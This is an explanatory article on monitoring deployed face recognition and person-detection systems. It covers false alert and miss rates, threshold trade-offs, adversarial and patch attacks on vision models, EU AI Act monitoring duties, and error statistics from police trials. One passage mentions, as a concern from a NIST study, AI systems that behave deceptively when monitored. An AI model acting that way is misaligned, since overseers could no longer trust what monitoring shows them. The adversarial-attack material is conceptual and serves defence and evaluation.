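# Monitoring deployed surveillance AI and training it to withstand adversarial attack

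## How surveillance classifiers work and how they fail

A surveillance classifier is a model that detects or identifies people in camera footage. Person detectors locate people in a frame. Face recognition systems compare passing faces with a watchlist of faces the operator is searching for. Re-identification models match images of the same person across different cameras. All of these systems make errors, at rates that depend on where they are used and who is being filmed.

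Monitoring and adversarial training help keep such a system reliable. Monitoring means tracking the system's errors once it is live and raising an alarm when they increase. Adversarial training means training the model on inputs deliberately altered to fool it, so that it withstands them better.

Better accuracy does not settle who may be watched, because even a system that never made an error would scan every passer-by. London's Metropolitan Police say live face recognition has helped them arrest about 2,500 wanted people since the start of 2024, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), while critics object to it on principle. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), High Court judges Holgate and Farbey ruled on a challenge to the legality of the force's policy.

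### From camera to alert

Much in live face recognition depends on how many pixels fall on each face. OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from the US forensic standards committees, gives the usual requirement as 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes. Adult eyes are about 64 millimetres apart, so putting 80 pixels between them takes roughly 1,250 pixels per metre of the scene. At that density, a two-megapixel camera, 1,920 pixels across, covers a strip only about 1.5 metres wide. The zone of recognition is the space in which faces are large and sharp enough for matching. It is usually smaller than the camera's field of view, so someone who walks past outside it can appear on the video without the system comparing their face with the watchlist.

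A face detector then searches each frame and draws a box around every face. A tracker links the boxes that belong to one person from frame to frame, so that a person walking past the camera does not set off many alerts. Some products raise the alert on the first frame that scores high enough, and others on the best frame before the person leaves. OSAC points out that analysts cannot use a log of first frames to tell how a stricter setting would have performed, because a later frame of the same person might have scored higher.

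The matcher runs next. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes its stages. Software first moves the face into a standard position, which is called alignment, and a neural network then turns the aligned face into a list of numbers called the template. The survey cites a case in which alignment raised one model's accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed about two thirds of its errors.

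The system compares the template with that of every watchlist image and gives each pair a similarity score. If the best score exceeds a set value, called the threshold, the system alerts a human operator to a possible match. A phone that unlocks by face makes one comparison, while a watchlist search makes thousands, each of which could produce a false match through accidental resemblance. If each image has a small, independent chance f of a false match, the chance of at least one among N images is 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N × f. A list ten times as long therefore produces about ten times as many false alerts.

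In the last step, an operator compares the two pictures side by side and judges whether they match. Under the British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), nobody may act on an alert alone, and staff calculate the false alert rate twice, before and after operators dismiss the alerts they think are wrong.

### False alerts, misses and the threshold

A false alert identifies someone who is not the person sought. A miss is a person the system should have reported but did not. Counting either requires knowing the true answer for each case, called its label, and labels come only from checking. An officer produces a label by stopping a person and establishing who they are. Nobody checks the thousands who walk by without an alert, so misses normally go unrecorded.

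In statistics, risk is the average loss over a specified population. If every error counts as a loss of 1 and every correct decision as 0, the risk is the error rate. The population must be specified because the miss rate, which is the risk among people on the watchlist, can differ by a factor of a thousand from the false alert rate, which is the risk among everyone else.

Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The system finds 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the rest, so it raises 9 true alerts and about 10 false ones. Slightly more than half of the alerts concern the wrong person, even though the false alert rate is only a tenth of the 1 in 1,000 that the British Transport Police treat as the upper limit in most settings. At that limit, the same 9 true alerts would come with about 100 false ones. If the crowd had included 100 people on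 the watchlist instead of 10, the original system would have raised 90 true alerts and about 10 false ones.

A single accuracy figure is close to useless here. By the same numbers, the system classified 99,989 of 100,000 people correctly, while a system that never raised an alert would have classified 99,990 correctly.

Operators can reduce one kind of error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measures this trade-off for one commercial product. The laboratory replayed street video in which 401 recruits had walked past police cameras nearly 4,000 times among ordinary crowds. It searched their faces against about 180,000 images, then divided the false alert rates by ten to estimate the rates for an 18,000-image watchlist. The table applies those estimates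 to the crowd above, with 100,000 passers-by and 10 people sought.

| Threshold | Sought people found | False alert rate | Expected misses | Expected false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 0.8 | 53 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 1.1 | 18 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 63 | 83.1% | below 1 in 20,000 | 1.7 | fewer than 5 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 lowers the recognition rate by seven percentage points and removes about 96% of the false alerts. The lower rows are based on very little data, though. The laboratory recorded seven false alerts at threshold 55, all from three people, and two at 60. It recorded none at 63, but the true rate could still be above zero.

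Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes how the force made such a choice. It asked the Police Chief Scientific Adviser about several settings, including 51 and 55. On the laboratory's figures, 51 would find 1.7 percentage points more of the people sought than 55, but add 0.23 points to the false alert rate. The adviser doubted that the gain was worth it, and the force chose 55. The 0.23 must refer to the 180,000-image list, since even a threshold of 50 gives a rate of only 0.05% on the shorter list. Scaled to 18,000 images and the crowd in the table, the lower setting would find 0.17 more of the people sought and produce 23 more false alerts.

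Thresholds do not carry over between products. Essex Police had earlier justified a setting of 0.6 or above with a test of another company's software, a mistake campaigners spotted, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

### Scoring a person detector

A person detector has to decide whether someone is there and put a box in the right place. The usual measure of the box's accuracy is intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, a predicted box of the same size shifted 25 pixels sideways shares 15,000 pixels with it out of a combined 25,000, a ratio of 0.6. A 40-pixel shift lowers the ratio to 0.43. The AP50 measure counts a box as correct if the ratio is at least 0.5.

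AP stands for average precision, and precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. To compute it, rank the boxes from most to least confident and go down the list, noting the precision each time the detector finds another real person. Add those values and divide by the number of real people. Say the footage contains four people and the detector reports five boxes, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. The precision at those points is 1, 1 and 3/4. The person whom the detector never found adds nothing, so AP50 is 2.75 divided by 4, or about 0.69. (Benchmarks smooth the calculation in slightly different ways.)

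AP50 is good for comparing two detectors because the ranking covers every possible threshold. It does not give the number of false alerts or misses at the threshold a site has chosen.

### Why errors rise after launch

Errors can rise because of a fault in the camera or software, a change in the scene or the people in it, or a deliberate attack. All three can cause the same missed detection, but they need different remedies. Engineers repair a fault. After a change in conditions, they may need to take new measurements, set a new threshold or retrain the model. To counter an attack, they need a model that is harder to fool or some check outside the model.

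Some faults are obvious, such as a camera knocked out of position. Overload is harder to notice. The British Transport Police warn that software with too many faces to process may skip frames to catch up, and it can then miss someone on the watchlist. Updates can also cause failures, because a template works only with the algorithm that made it. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official glossary for forces in England and Wales, notes that changing the algorithm means making new templates from the original images.

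Changes in the scene include low sun, rain and denser crowds in which people hide one another's faces. The racial mix of the crowd also affects the false alert rate. In the National Physical Laboratory test at threshold 45, with a 180,000-image list, Black participants set off false alerts on an average of 3.52% of their walks and white participants on 0.12%. A fair estimate for an 18,000-image list is a tenth of each rate. At those rates, a crowd that is 90% white and 10% Black would have a false alert rate of about 0.05%. An evenly split crowd would have a rate of 0.18%, nearly four times as high, with the same software and settings. At threshold 55 the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups, but there were only seven false alerts in all, too few to make finding one likely.

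This is why a test before launch cannot establish how well a system will perform afterwards. A test estimates the risk only on the footage used in it. The laboratory's video came from five bright, sunny days in July and August 2022, and participants were told not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera. Even so, the share of people found at threshold 55 ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on one day at Piccadilly Circus, partly because different people took part.

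A field trial in Essex produced a much larger gap. Biometric Update reported that University of Cambridge researchers used paid actors to test the system Essex Police had in service, also from Corsight, and that it found 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at threshold 55. The laboratory's figure at that threshold was 89%. Both results can be right, because the places, the participants and possibly the software version differed, but the laboratory figure greatly overestimated how well the system would do in the Essex trial. The force paused its deployments after the Cambridge study, and its supplier has since altered the software, so the 50.7% may also be out of date.

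In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that controlled tests cannot account for real-world dynamics. They write mainly about generative AI, but their categories suit cameras quite well. They separate the monitoring of function, infrastructure and security, which roughly correspond to changed conditions, faults and attacks.

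### Deliberate attack

An attacker searches for inputs on which a model fails. These inputs may be so rare in ordinary footage that they barely affect the average error rate, so a system can do well in every routine test and still be easy to fool.

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that the model errs. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, write the attacker's problem as a search for the change δ that makes the model's loss as large as possible:

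max L(x + δ, θ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, y its label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss that training reduces. The condition on the right means no pixel value may change by more than ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets each value change by up to about 3% of that range, which is hard to see.

In a patch attack, the attacker can change one visible region of the scene, such as a printed pattern, as much as they like, but nothing outside it. For a street camera, this is often more realistic than an attack that precisely alters every pixel, because that generally requires access to the video stream, while a patch only has to be in view.

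A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and observe the results. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Few people outside a supplier could mount a white-box attack on its product, but defenders study these attacks anyway because they test the system against a worst-case adversary (NIST, 2025).

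A threat model for surveillance should also cover the attacker's aim. Someone facing a watchlist search may want to avoid a match or to pass as another person. Attacks on a detector can make it miss people, misplace the bounding boxes around them, or report people who are not there. Enough of these false alerts could overwhelm the operators.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with, and robust accuracy is accuracy under a specified attack. If a model classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 600 of those stay correct under an attack with a budget of 8, its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 60%. Testers can compare a detector's AP50 with and without the attack in the same way. Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the threat model, because the same model could do far better against a budget of 2 and far worse against a patch. The 60%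 is also only an upper limit for those 1,000 images, since a better attack within the same budget may make the model misclassify some of the 600.

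## Writing the monitoring plan

A monitoring plan sets out, before a system goes live, which errors staff will track, how many they will accept and what they will do when the number rises. After a day with 12 false alerts, someone can usually find a reason why 12 is acceptable, but that is harder if the force wrote down a limit of 8 before the system went live.

An imaginary police force uses live face recognition 12 times a month. Each deployment scans about 20,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 18,000 images, using the product that the National Physical Laboratory tested, set to a threshold of 55.

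### From a harm to a limit

The plan starts from a harm, such as officers stopping someone they are not looking for. It then defines a loss, a number that staff can record for each case and that rises with the harm. For judging whether the system has got worse, the number of false alerts per passer-by is a better guide than the share of alerts that are wrong. That share depends heavily on how many wanted people happen to walk by, which hardly affects the number of false alerts per passer-by.

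The baseline, also known as the source risk, is the risk measured under the approved conditions. For the imaginary force, it is one false alert per 5,700 passers-by, or three to four false alerts per deployment. That figure is uncertain because it rests on only seven false alerts. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of seven runs from 2.8 to 14.4, which puts the true rate between about 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 2,800. Even that range is too narrow, since all seven alerts came from three people. If the force set its limit at 1 in 4,000, it could get alarms even if the system had not changed.

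The tolerated excess is how far the force will let the risk rise above the baseline. A harmful shift is a change in the inputs that pushes the risk past that level. Choosing the level means deciding how many mistaken alerts the public should bear, so a senior officer, not the supplier, should make and sign the decision. Here 1 in 2,500 would be a reasonable limit. It allows eight false alerts per deployment, which is just above the baseline's range of uncertainty and well below the British Transport Police's usual ceiling of 1 in 1,000.

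Baseline performance can also be poor, as the low recognition rate in the Essex trial suggests. A force that treated its first month as normal could keep a poor system for years without noticing the problem, because performance had not fallen. The plan therefore needs a minimum standard as well as a measure of change.

An overall limit can hide a large excess in one group, so the limit should apply to each group separately. Suppose the crowd is 90% white and 10% Black, and the false alert rate for white passers-by stays at 1 in 5,700. The rate for Black passers-by could reach about 1 in 410, nearly 14 times as high, before the overall rate reached 1 in 2,500.

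Staff then choose where the data will come from and how often to check it. For false alerts, they use the checked outcome of each alert. Misses leave no such record, so the force has to put volunteers on the watchlist, have them walk past the cameras, and count how often the system finds them. Checking too rarely can let errors build up. If the false alert rate jumped to 1 in 1,000 just after a monthly review, the system would raise about 240 false alerts before the next review instead of the usual 42. More frequent checks would catch the jump sooner, but they need a statistical test designed for repeated use.

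### Deciding the response in advance

Every limit needs a named person with the authority to act when it is crossed. The commander of a deployment is a poor choice because they are also under pressure to make arrests. The plan should also specify what the named person will do, depending on why the limit was crossed.

The mildest response is closer review, in which staff re-examine recent alerts, check the cameras and look for a pattern. Raising the threshold quickly reduces false alerts. Moving it from 55 to 60 would cut them from three or four per deployment to about one, but it would also lower the share of wanted people found by 2.6 percentage points, so it would make a rise in misses worse.

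Rollback means returning to the previous version of the software. It helps only if an update caused the problem and the force kept the old templates or the original images. Suspension is for errors above the hard limit, or for a rise that nobody can explain within a set number of days. Its drawback is that the system finds no one while it is off.

The plan below is an illustration. The baselines for false alerts and misses come from the laboratory test, and the other figures are invented.

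| Harm | Loss | Baseline and limit | Data and interval | Person responsible | Action on alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers stop the wrong people | False alerts per passer-by | Baseline 1 in 5,700; limit 1 in 2,500 | Checked outcome of every alert, after each deployment | Head of the face recognition unit | Review recent alerts and raise the threshold to 60; suspend above 1 in 1,000 |
| One ethnic group bears more of the errors | The same rate for each group | No reliable baseline; limit 1 in 2,500 for every group | Checked alerts and a hand count of a sample of the crowd, quarterly | Equality lead | Outside review within ten days; suspend at the sites concerned if it confirms the excess |
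| Wanted people pass unnoticed | Share of volunteer walks without an alert | Baseline 10.7%; limit 20% | 60 walks a month | Technical lead | Inspect cameras; roll back if the rise followed an update |
| Software skips frames under load | Share of frames skipped | Baseline 0.1%; limit 1% | System log, every minute | Engineer on duty | Disconnect one camera; suspend if skipping continues |
| Operators accept wrong matches | Share of wrong test pairs accepted | Baseline 5%; limit 10% | 100 test pairs a month | Training lead | Require two operators to agree on each alert |
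| Someone deliberately fools the system | Confirmed attacks | Baseline none; limit none | Review of odd clips and tip-offs, weekly | Security lead | Preserve the footage, tell the supplier and post extra officers |

The top row counts alerts before operators dismiss any, because it measures the software. Otherwise, a good operator could hide a failing matcher for months by rejecting its mistakes, and the force would find out only when that operator was away. The test of operators needs its own row because a matcher that performs as well as ever will still cause wrongful stops if the people checking its alerts grow careless.

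### Finding what the plan leaves out

A plan like this covers only the harms its writers thought of. Rao and colleagues offer a way to look for others in a March 2026 report for NIST. They drew on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks into themes, which led to six categories of monitoring.

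Functionality monitoring, covered in the top three rows of the table, checks whether the system still works as intended. Operational monitoring checks for infrastructure problems such as skipped frames, dead cameras and full disks. Human factors monitoring covers the people who use the system. For a watchlist, these are mainly the operators, who may start to accept or dismiss alerts out of habit. Security monitoring checks for attacks and misuse.

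The table has nothing for the other two categories. Compliance monitoring would check that every face on the watchlist meets the legal criteria, because even an accurate match is a failure if the person should not be on the list. It would also check that staff remove expired entries and that the force uses the system only for approved purposes.

A false alert rate does not measure large-scale impacts, meaning effects on society as a whole, because it can stay flat while the harm grows. If a force with a rate of 1 in 5,700 goes from scanning one million faces a year to ten million, its false alerts rise from about 175 to about 1,750, but the rate stays the same and triggers no alarm. The plan could add a yearly count of people scanned in each neighbourhood and a survey of whether people avoid places or protests where the cameras operate.

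Participants in the same study said they had no agreed way to set baselines or decide which deviations should trigger action. They also lacked reliable labels and struggled to detect gradual change. One complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others raised the cost of monitoring, the shortage of trained staff and the risk that monitoring itself invades privacy. The privacy risk is especially serious for cameras. To find out whom the system missed, a force might want to keep the faces of everyone it did not flag, which would expand surveillance. Volunteer walks avoid the need to keep those faces.

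Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. For example, a force might track false alerts closely but never test for misses.

The study records what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how common each difficulty is or test any remedies. The only security-specific problem it reports, AI systems that behave deceptively when monitored, hardly applies to a face matcher, because its attackers are people outside the system. The complaint about missing baselines applies much more.

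### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union is making parts of such a plan a legal duty. The AI Act, passed in 2024, distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Its strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that identify people remotely by their faces. A detector that only counts people does not identify them biometrically, though another heading of the annex could cover it. Since February 2025 the Act has barred police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. The imaginary force could not run a broad watchlist in the EU. British forces are outside the Act, but their suppliers must comply if they sell in the EU.

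*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires providers to follow a written monitoring plan for collecting and analysing data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. The plan is part of the technical documentation, so regulators can ask for it.

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and pass relevant information back to the provider. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay, and suspend use. A plan that fixes the grounds for suspension in advance makes this duty much easier to carry out. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides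 otherwise. Six months of logs is not enough to compare how the system performs in low sun from one winter to the next, so a force should keep yearly summaries even if it deletes the logs.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions, which gives the deployer a first baseline. The article treats errors and faults separately from attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a similar division in machine learning between robustness to natural changes in the input and to adversarial ones. Providers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, among other threats. The article sets no minimum accuracy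 under attack and does not prescribe adversarial training, so a buyer should ask the provider which attacks it tested and how strong they were.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of Articles 15 and 26 for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also replaced a planned binding template, due in February 2026, with guidance on monitoring plans and a voluntary template. The regulation requires the European Commission to issue these by 2 September 2027, which leaves providers three months to use them before the main duties begin.

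The provisions that set the delay do not mention Article 72 or the incident-reporting rules in Article 73. On paper, both have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not start for Annex III until December 2027. Before then, a regulator probably could not enforce Articles 72 and 73 against a face recognition supplier, although the text does not settle the point.

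A system already on the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Retraining a model to resist attack could count as a significant change and make the full requirements apply sooner, which may give suppliers a reason to delay it. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, a substantial modification to a system already under the rules also requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets them.

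To compare false alerts between ethnic groups, as in the second row of the example plan, staff need sensitive data about people. The same amending regulation does not require deployers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but it lets them process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct it. The safeguards include deleting the data once they have corrected the bias.

### Reporting a serious incident

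The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For face recognition, the most likely of these is a breach of rights. An arrest based on a false alert might qualify, but a two-minute conversation with an officer probably would not.

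Many cases will fall between the two. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) calls the difficulty of applying the threshold uniformly a main problem with the scheme. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on the threshold, but had not published a final version when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* in summer 2026. Until the final version is published, a force could set its own rule. For example, a lawyer could review every wrongful arrest within 24 hours and record whether it is reportable.

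Under Article 73, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

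The reporting clock can start when the deployer learns of an incident, so any delay in telling the provider shortens the time left to investigate. If a police force learns on 3 March that it arrested the wrong man, the report may be due by 18 March. If the force waits ten days to tell the provider, five days remain for the investigation. Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider immediately, so the plan should name a contact at the provider and a deputy.

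The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule can conflict with the plan's instruction to roll back the system, because rollback may erase the evidence. The safe order is to suspend the system, copy the software, settings and logs, notify the authorities, and only then restore the old version.

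### When the supplier cannot see the errors

Under Article 72, the provider's duty to collect performance data does not cover "sensitive operational data" held by law enforcement deployers. The Act defines these as data about preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Article 26 has a matching exemption, so police need not send such data to the provider or the regulator under their own monitoring duty. These exemptions matter a great deal for police cameras because the provider, which can retrain the model, may never see the cases in which the model failed.

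There is a good argument for the exemption. A watchlist reveals whom the police are looking for, and the time and place of an alert can reveal how. If the police shared this information with the supplier, a private company that may be abroad, it could also leak through the supplier's staff or servers. A suspect who learned of an alert could flee or destroy evidence. People flagged by mistake, who did nothing wrong, may also not want a software company to hold images of their faces.

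However, some faults become visible only when someone combines data from many users. Suppose a defect in how the software handles one kind of headwear causes two extra false alerts per force each quarter. No single force would notice, but a supplier with the records of 15 forces would see 30 similar cases and could probably find the cause quickly. The exemption also relies heavily on the police's own judgment, because neither article names anyone to check a force's claim that its data are sensitive. The public can't easily check either, since Osborne Clarke's text shows that police biometric systems are registered in a part of the EU database closed to the public.

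There is a strong case for keeping names, images and locations secret, but a weak one for totals. It is hard to see how telling a supplier that version 4.2 raised 11 false alerts among 60,000 passers-by in rain could harm a prosecution. The definition probably does not cover such a figure, and the exemption limits a duty to share without forbidding sharing.

A force can therefore close much of the gap by contract. It can agree to send the supplier counts of passers-by and false alerts for each deployment, along with the threshold, software version, lighting and a short code for the apparent cause. The volunteers from the monthly walks can consent to the supplier using their images, so that its engineers can study real misses without exposing an investigation. For faults that appear only in sensitive footage, the force can run the supplier's diagnostic program on its own computers and send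 back the totals.

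## Measuring errors from live records

A live face recognition system leaves a record each time it raises an alert. A good record holds the two pictures compared, the match score, the time and place, and whatever officers found out when they checked. The system keeps almost no data about anyone else. During a police trial in Western Australia from June to October 2026, it immediately deleted all data about anyone who did not set off an alert, according to the Western Australian Government's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. That protects passers-by, but it also leaves no record of any wanted person the system failed to recognise.

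### False alerts per scan and per alert

The Western Australian trial included 100 deployments at 43 locations. The system scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of them false. Police gave the error rate as 0.00065%, which is the share of scanned faces that led to a false alert, or one in 153,000. Of the alerts, 3.1% were false, or one in 32.

The smaller figure is the chance that a scan produces a false alert, which someone deciding whether to walk past the van would want to know. An officer looking at an alert needs the larger figure, as does the person the officer is about to stop.

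The rate per alert depends heavily on who is in the crowd, as the base-rate example showed. At the Perth Royal Show, the system scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts, or about one per 15,000 faces. Elsewhere in the trial it raised one per 4,200. If the false-alert rate per face were the same everywhere, one or two of the show's alerts would have been false, or roughly 10%, compared with under 3% elsewhere. Officers at the show would then have had more reason to doubt an alert, even though the software would have performed no worse there.

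Bill Rowlings, chief executive of Civil Liberties Australia, accused the police of "severely gilding the lily" with their 0.00065% figure. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, says Rowlings proposed looking instead at how many of the 122 people arrested during the trial are convicted. By that measure, the error rate would be 50% if courts convicted only half of them. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, called the number of false alerts very low, though "not zero". He said that none of the nine false alerts led to an arrest or a complaint, but that officers did question each person.

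Rowlings is right that 0.00065% is a poor guide to how far to trust an alert, but convictions would be a worse one. A court may acquit someone whom the system recognised correctly, and the proposed measure would count that as an error. It would also leave out all nine people whom the system misidentified, since police arrested none of them. The arrests may not even correspond to alerts, since EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) notes that the police summary does not specify how many arrests followed directly from an alert. Rowlings also objected that police scanned all these people without reasonable suspicion, an objection that applies whatever the error rate is.

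If officers questioned all nine people, the count seems to include no alert that an officer rejected at the screen because the two pictures plainly showed different people. Perhaps that never happened in 292 alerts. If it did, and police left those cases out, 3.1% is the error rate after human review, and the software's own rate is higher. The British Transport Police avoid this ambiguity by calculating the rate both before and after review.

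Published error counts can differ. For the trial's first week, Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* gives two false alerts out of 33, while Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Unreliable Facial Recognition Technology Will Soon Be Used by Police Nationwide* gives one. Someone may have reclassified an alert after a later review. The one-alert difference changes the share of alerts counted as false from 3% to 6%, so a police force should keep the original label, the revised one and the reason for the change.

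Alerts that nobody checks cause a bigger problem. In New Zealand, the supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island reported one case of mistaken identity in 1,747 alerts. But its staff had approached only about half of the people flagged, and they got the wrong person five times in roughly 875 approaches. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* puts the error rate at 1 in 175, ten times the company's figure. The rate among the other 870 or so alerts is unknown, and it could well be higher because staff may have held back when a match looked doubtful. A force should record unchecked alerts in a separate column and not treat them as correct.

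More can be calculated from some British figures than from others. Essex Police recorded 383,356 match attempts and 61 alerts, one of them false, over 38 deployments, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025). That is about one false alert per 383,000 attempts, and 1.6% of alerts were false.

Recent press totals for London's Metropolitan Police allow neither calculation. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, leading to 173 arrests, or one per 2,700 people. It gives no number of alerts or false alerts. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) gives 1.7 million scans and 44 arrests across London in the first four months of 2026, or one arrest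 per 39,000 scans. The figure of 44 is probably incomplete, since the total of about 2,500 arrests since the start of 2024 works out at 70 or more a month. Even a reliable arrest count could not replace the missing numbers, because arrests depend on whom the police put on the watchlist and what they do after a match.

Comparing forces also requires knowing how long each watchlist was. Western Australia's held about 4,000 photos in the first week. If false alerts rise in proportion to the list's length, a list of 18,000 similar photos would have produced about 40 false alerts in the trial instead of nine.

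### What a small count can establish

Nine is a small number, and a second trial under identical conditions might well have produced six or thirteen. Suppose false alerts occur independently and at a steady rate, so that a trial of this size produces λ of them on average. The chance of seeing exactly k is then given by the Poisson formula:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The 95% range for λ covers the values at which a count of nine would not be surprising. If λ were 4.1, a trial would produce nine or more false alerts only 2.5% of the time. If λ were 17.1, it would produce nine or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Nine observed false alerts are therefore compatible with an expected count of about 4 to 17, which for Western Australia is between 1.4% and 5.8% of alerts.

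When a check finds no errors, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate. If each case has a chance p of error, the chance of n cases in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A force that has checked 200 alerts and found none false can therefore rule out an error rate much above 1.5%, but not one of 1%.

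A trial at the port of Holyhead in Wales illustrates the rule of three. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) lists the results, and Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* gives the totals as about 7,500 faces and no false alerts. The target was a false alert rate of at most 0.1% of faces. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.04% for 7,500 faces, so the trial met its target. The first deployment alone, with 2,038 faces, would not have been enough, because its upper limit is 0.15%. It takes 3,000 faces without a false alert to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

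The same trial provides almost no evidence about the reliability of an alert. It led to two interventions. If those came from the only two alerts, both correct, the true share of wrong alerts could still be as high as 78%. (The shortcut fails for such small numbers, and the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).)

*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the system. The table compares the four records.

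| Deployments | Faces scanned | False alerts | Observed rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | 1,380,882 | 9 | 1 in 153,000 | 1 in 335,000 to 1 in 81,000 |
| Essex | 383,356 | 1 | 1 in 383,000 | 1 in 15 million to 1 in 69,000 |
| London rail | over 500,000 | 1 | about 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 20 million to 1 in 90,000 |
| Holyhead | about 7,500 | 0 | none observed | zero to 1 in 2,500 |

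On the observed rates, Essex did more than twice as well as Western Australia, and London's railways did better still. But the ranges overlap so much that all three systems could have the same true rate. A buyer who used these numbers to choose between suppliers would be relying mostly on chance differences.

The true ranges are probably wider, because false alerts are not independent. The laboratory's seven alerts, for example, came from three people. A commuter who resembles someone on the watchlist may set off an alert every morning, and ten alerts about one commuter contain much less information than ten about different people. Staff should record whether each false alert is about someone the system has flagged before. They should also avoid recalculating these ranges after every deployment and acting on the first bad one, because repeated checking needs a different kind of test.

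### Finding misses with volunteers

The London rail result could mean that nobody on the watchlist walked past, or that people on it did and the system missed them. The number of false alerts does not show which happened, because a system that recognised nobody would also produce very few.

A seeded test, such as the volunteer walks in the monitoring plan, can measure how often the system misses people on the watchlist. The force marks the volunteers' watchlist entries with a code so that officers do not stop them. Someone independent of the system notes the time of each walk through the zone of recognition. This gives the number of times that people on the watchlist passed through, which live records lack. Staff compare those times with the alerts and count a walk with no matching alert as a miss. If the operators do not know who the volunteers are, the test can also measure how often an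 operator wrongly dismisses a correct alert.

Volunteers whose faces are not on the watchlist are useful too. Any alert they set off is false, and the force already knows their age, sex and ethnic group. This let the National Physical Laboratory compare false alert rates between groups in the Corsight test.

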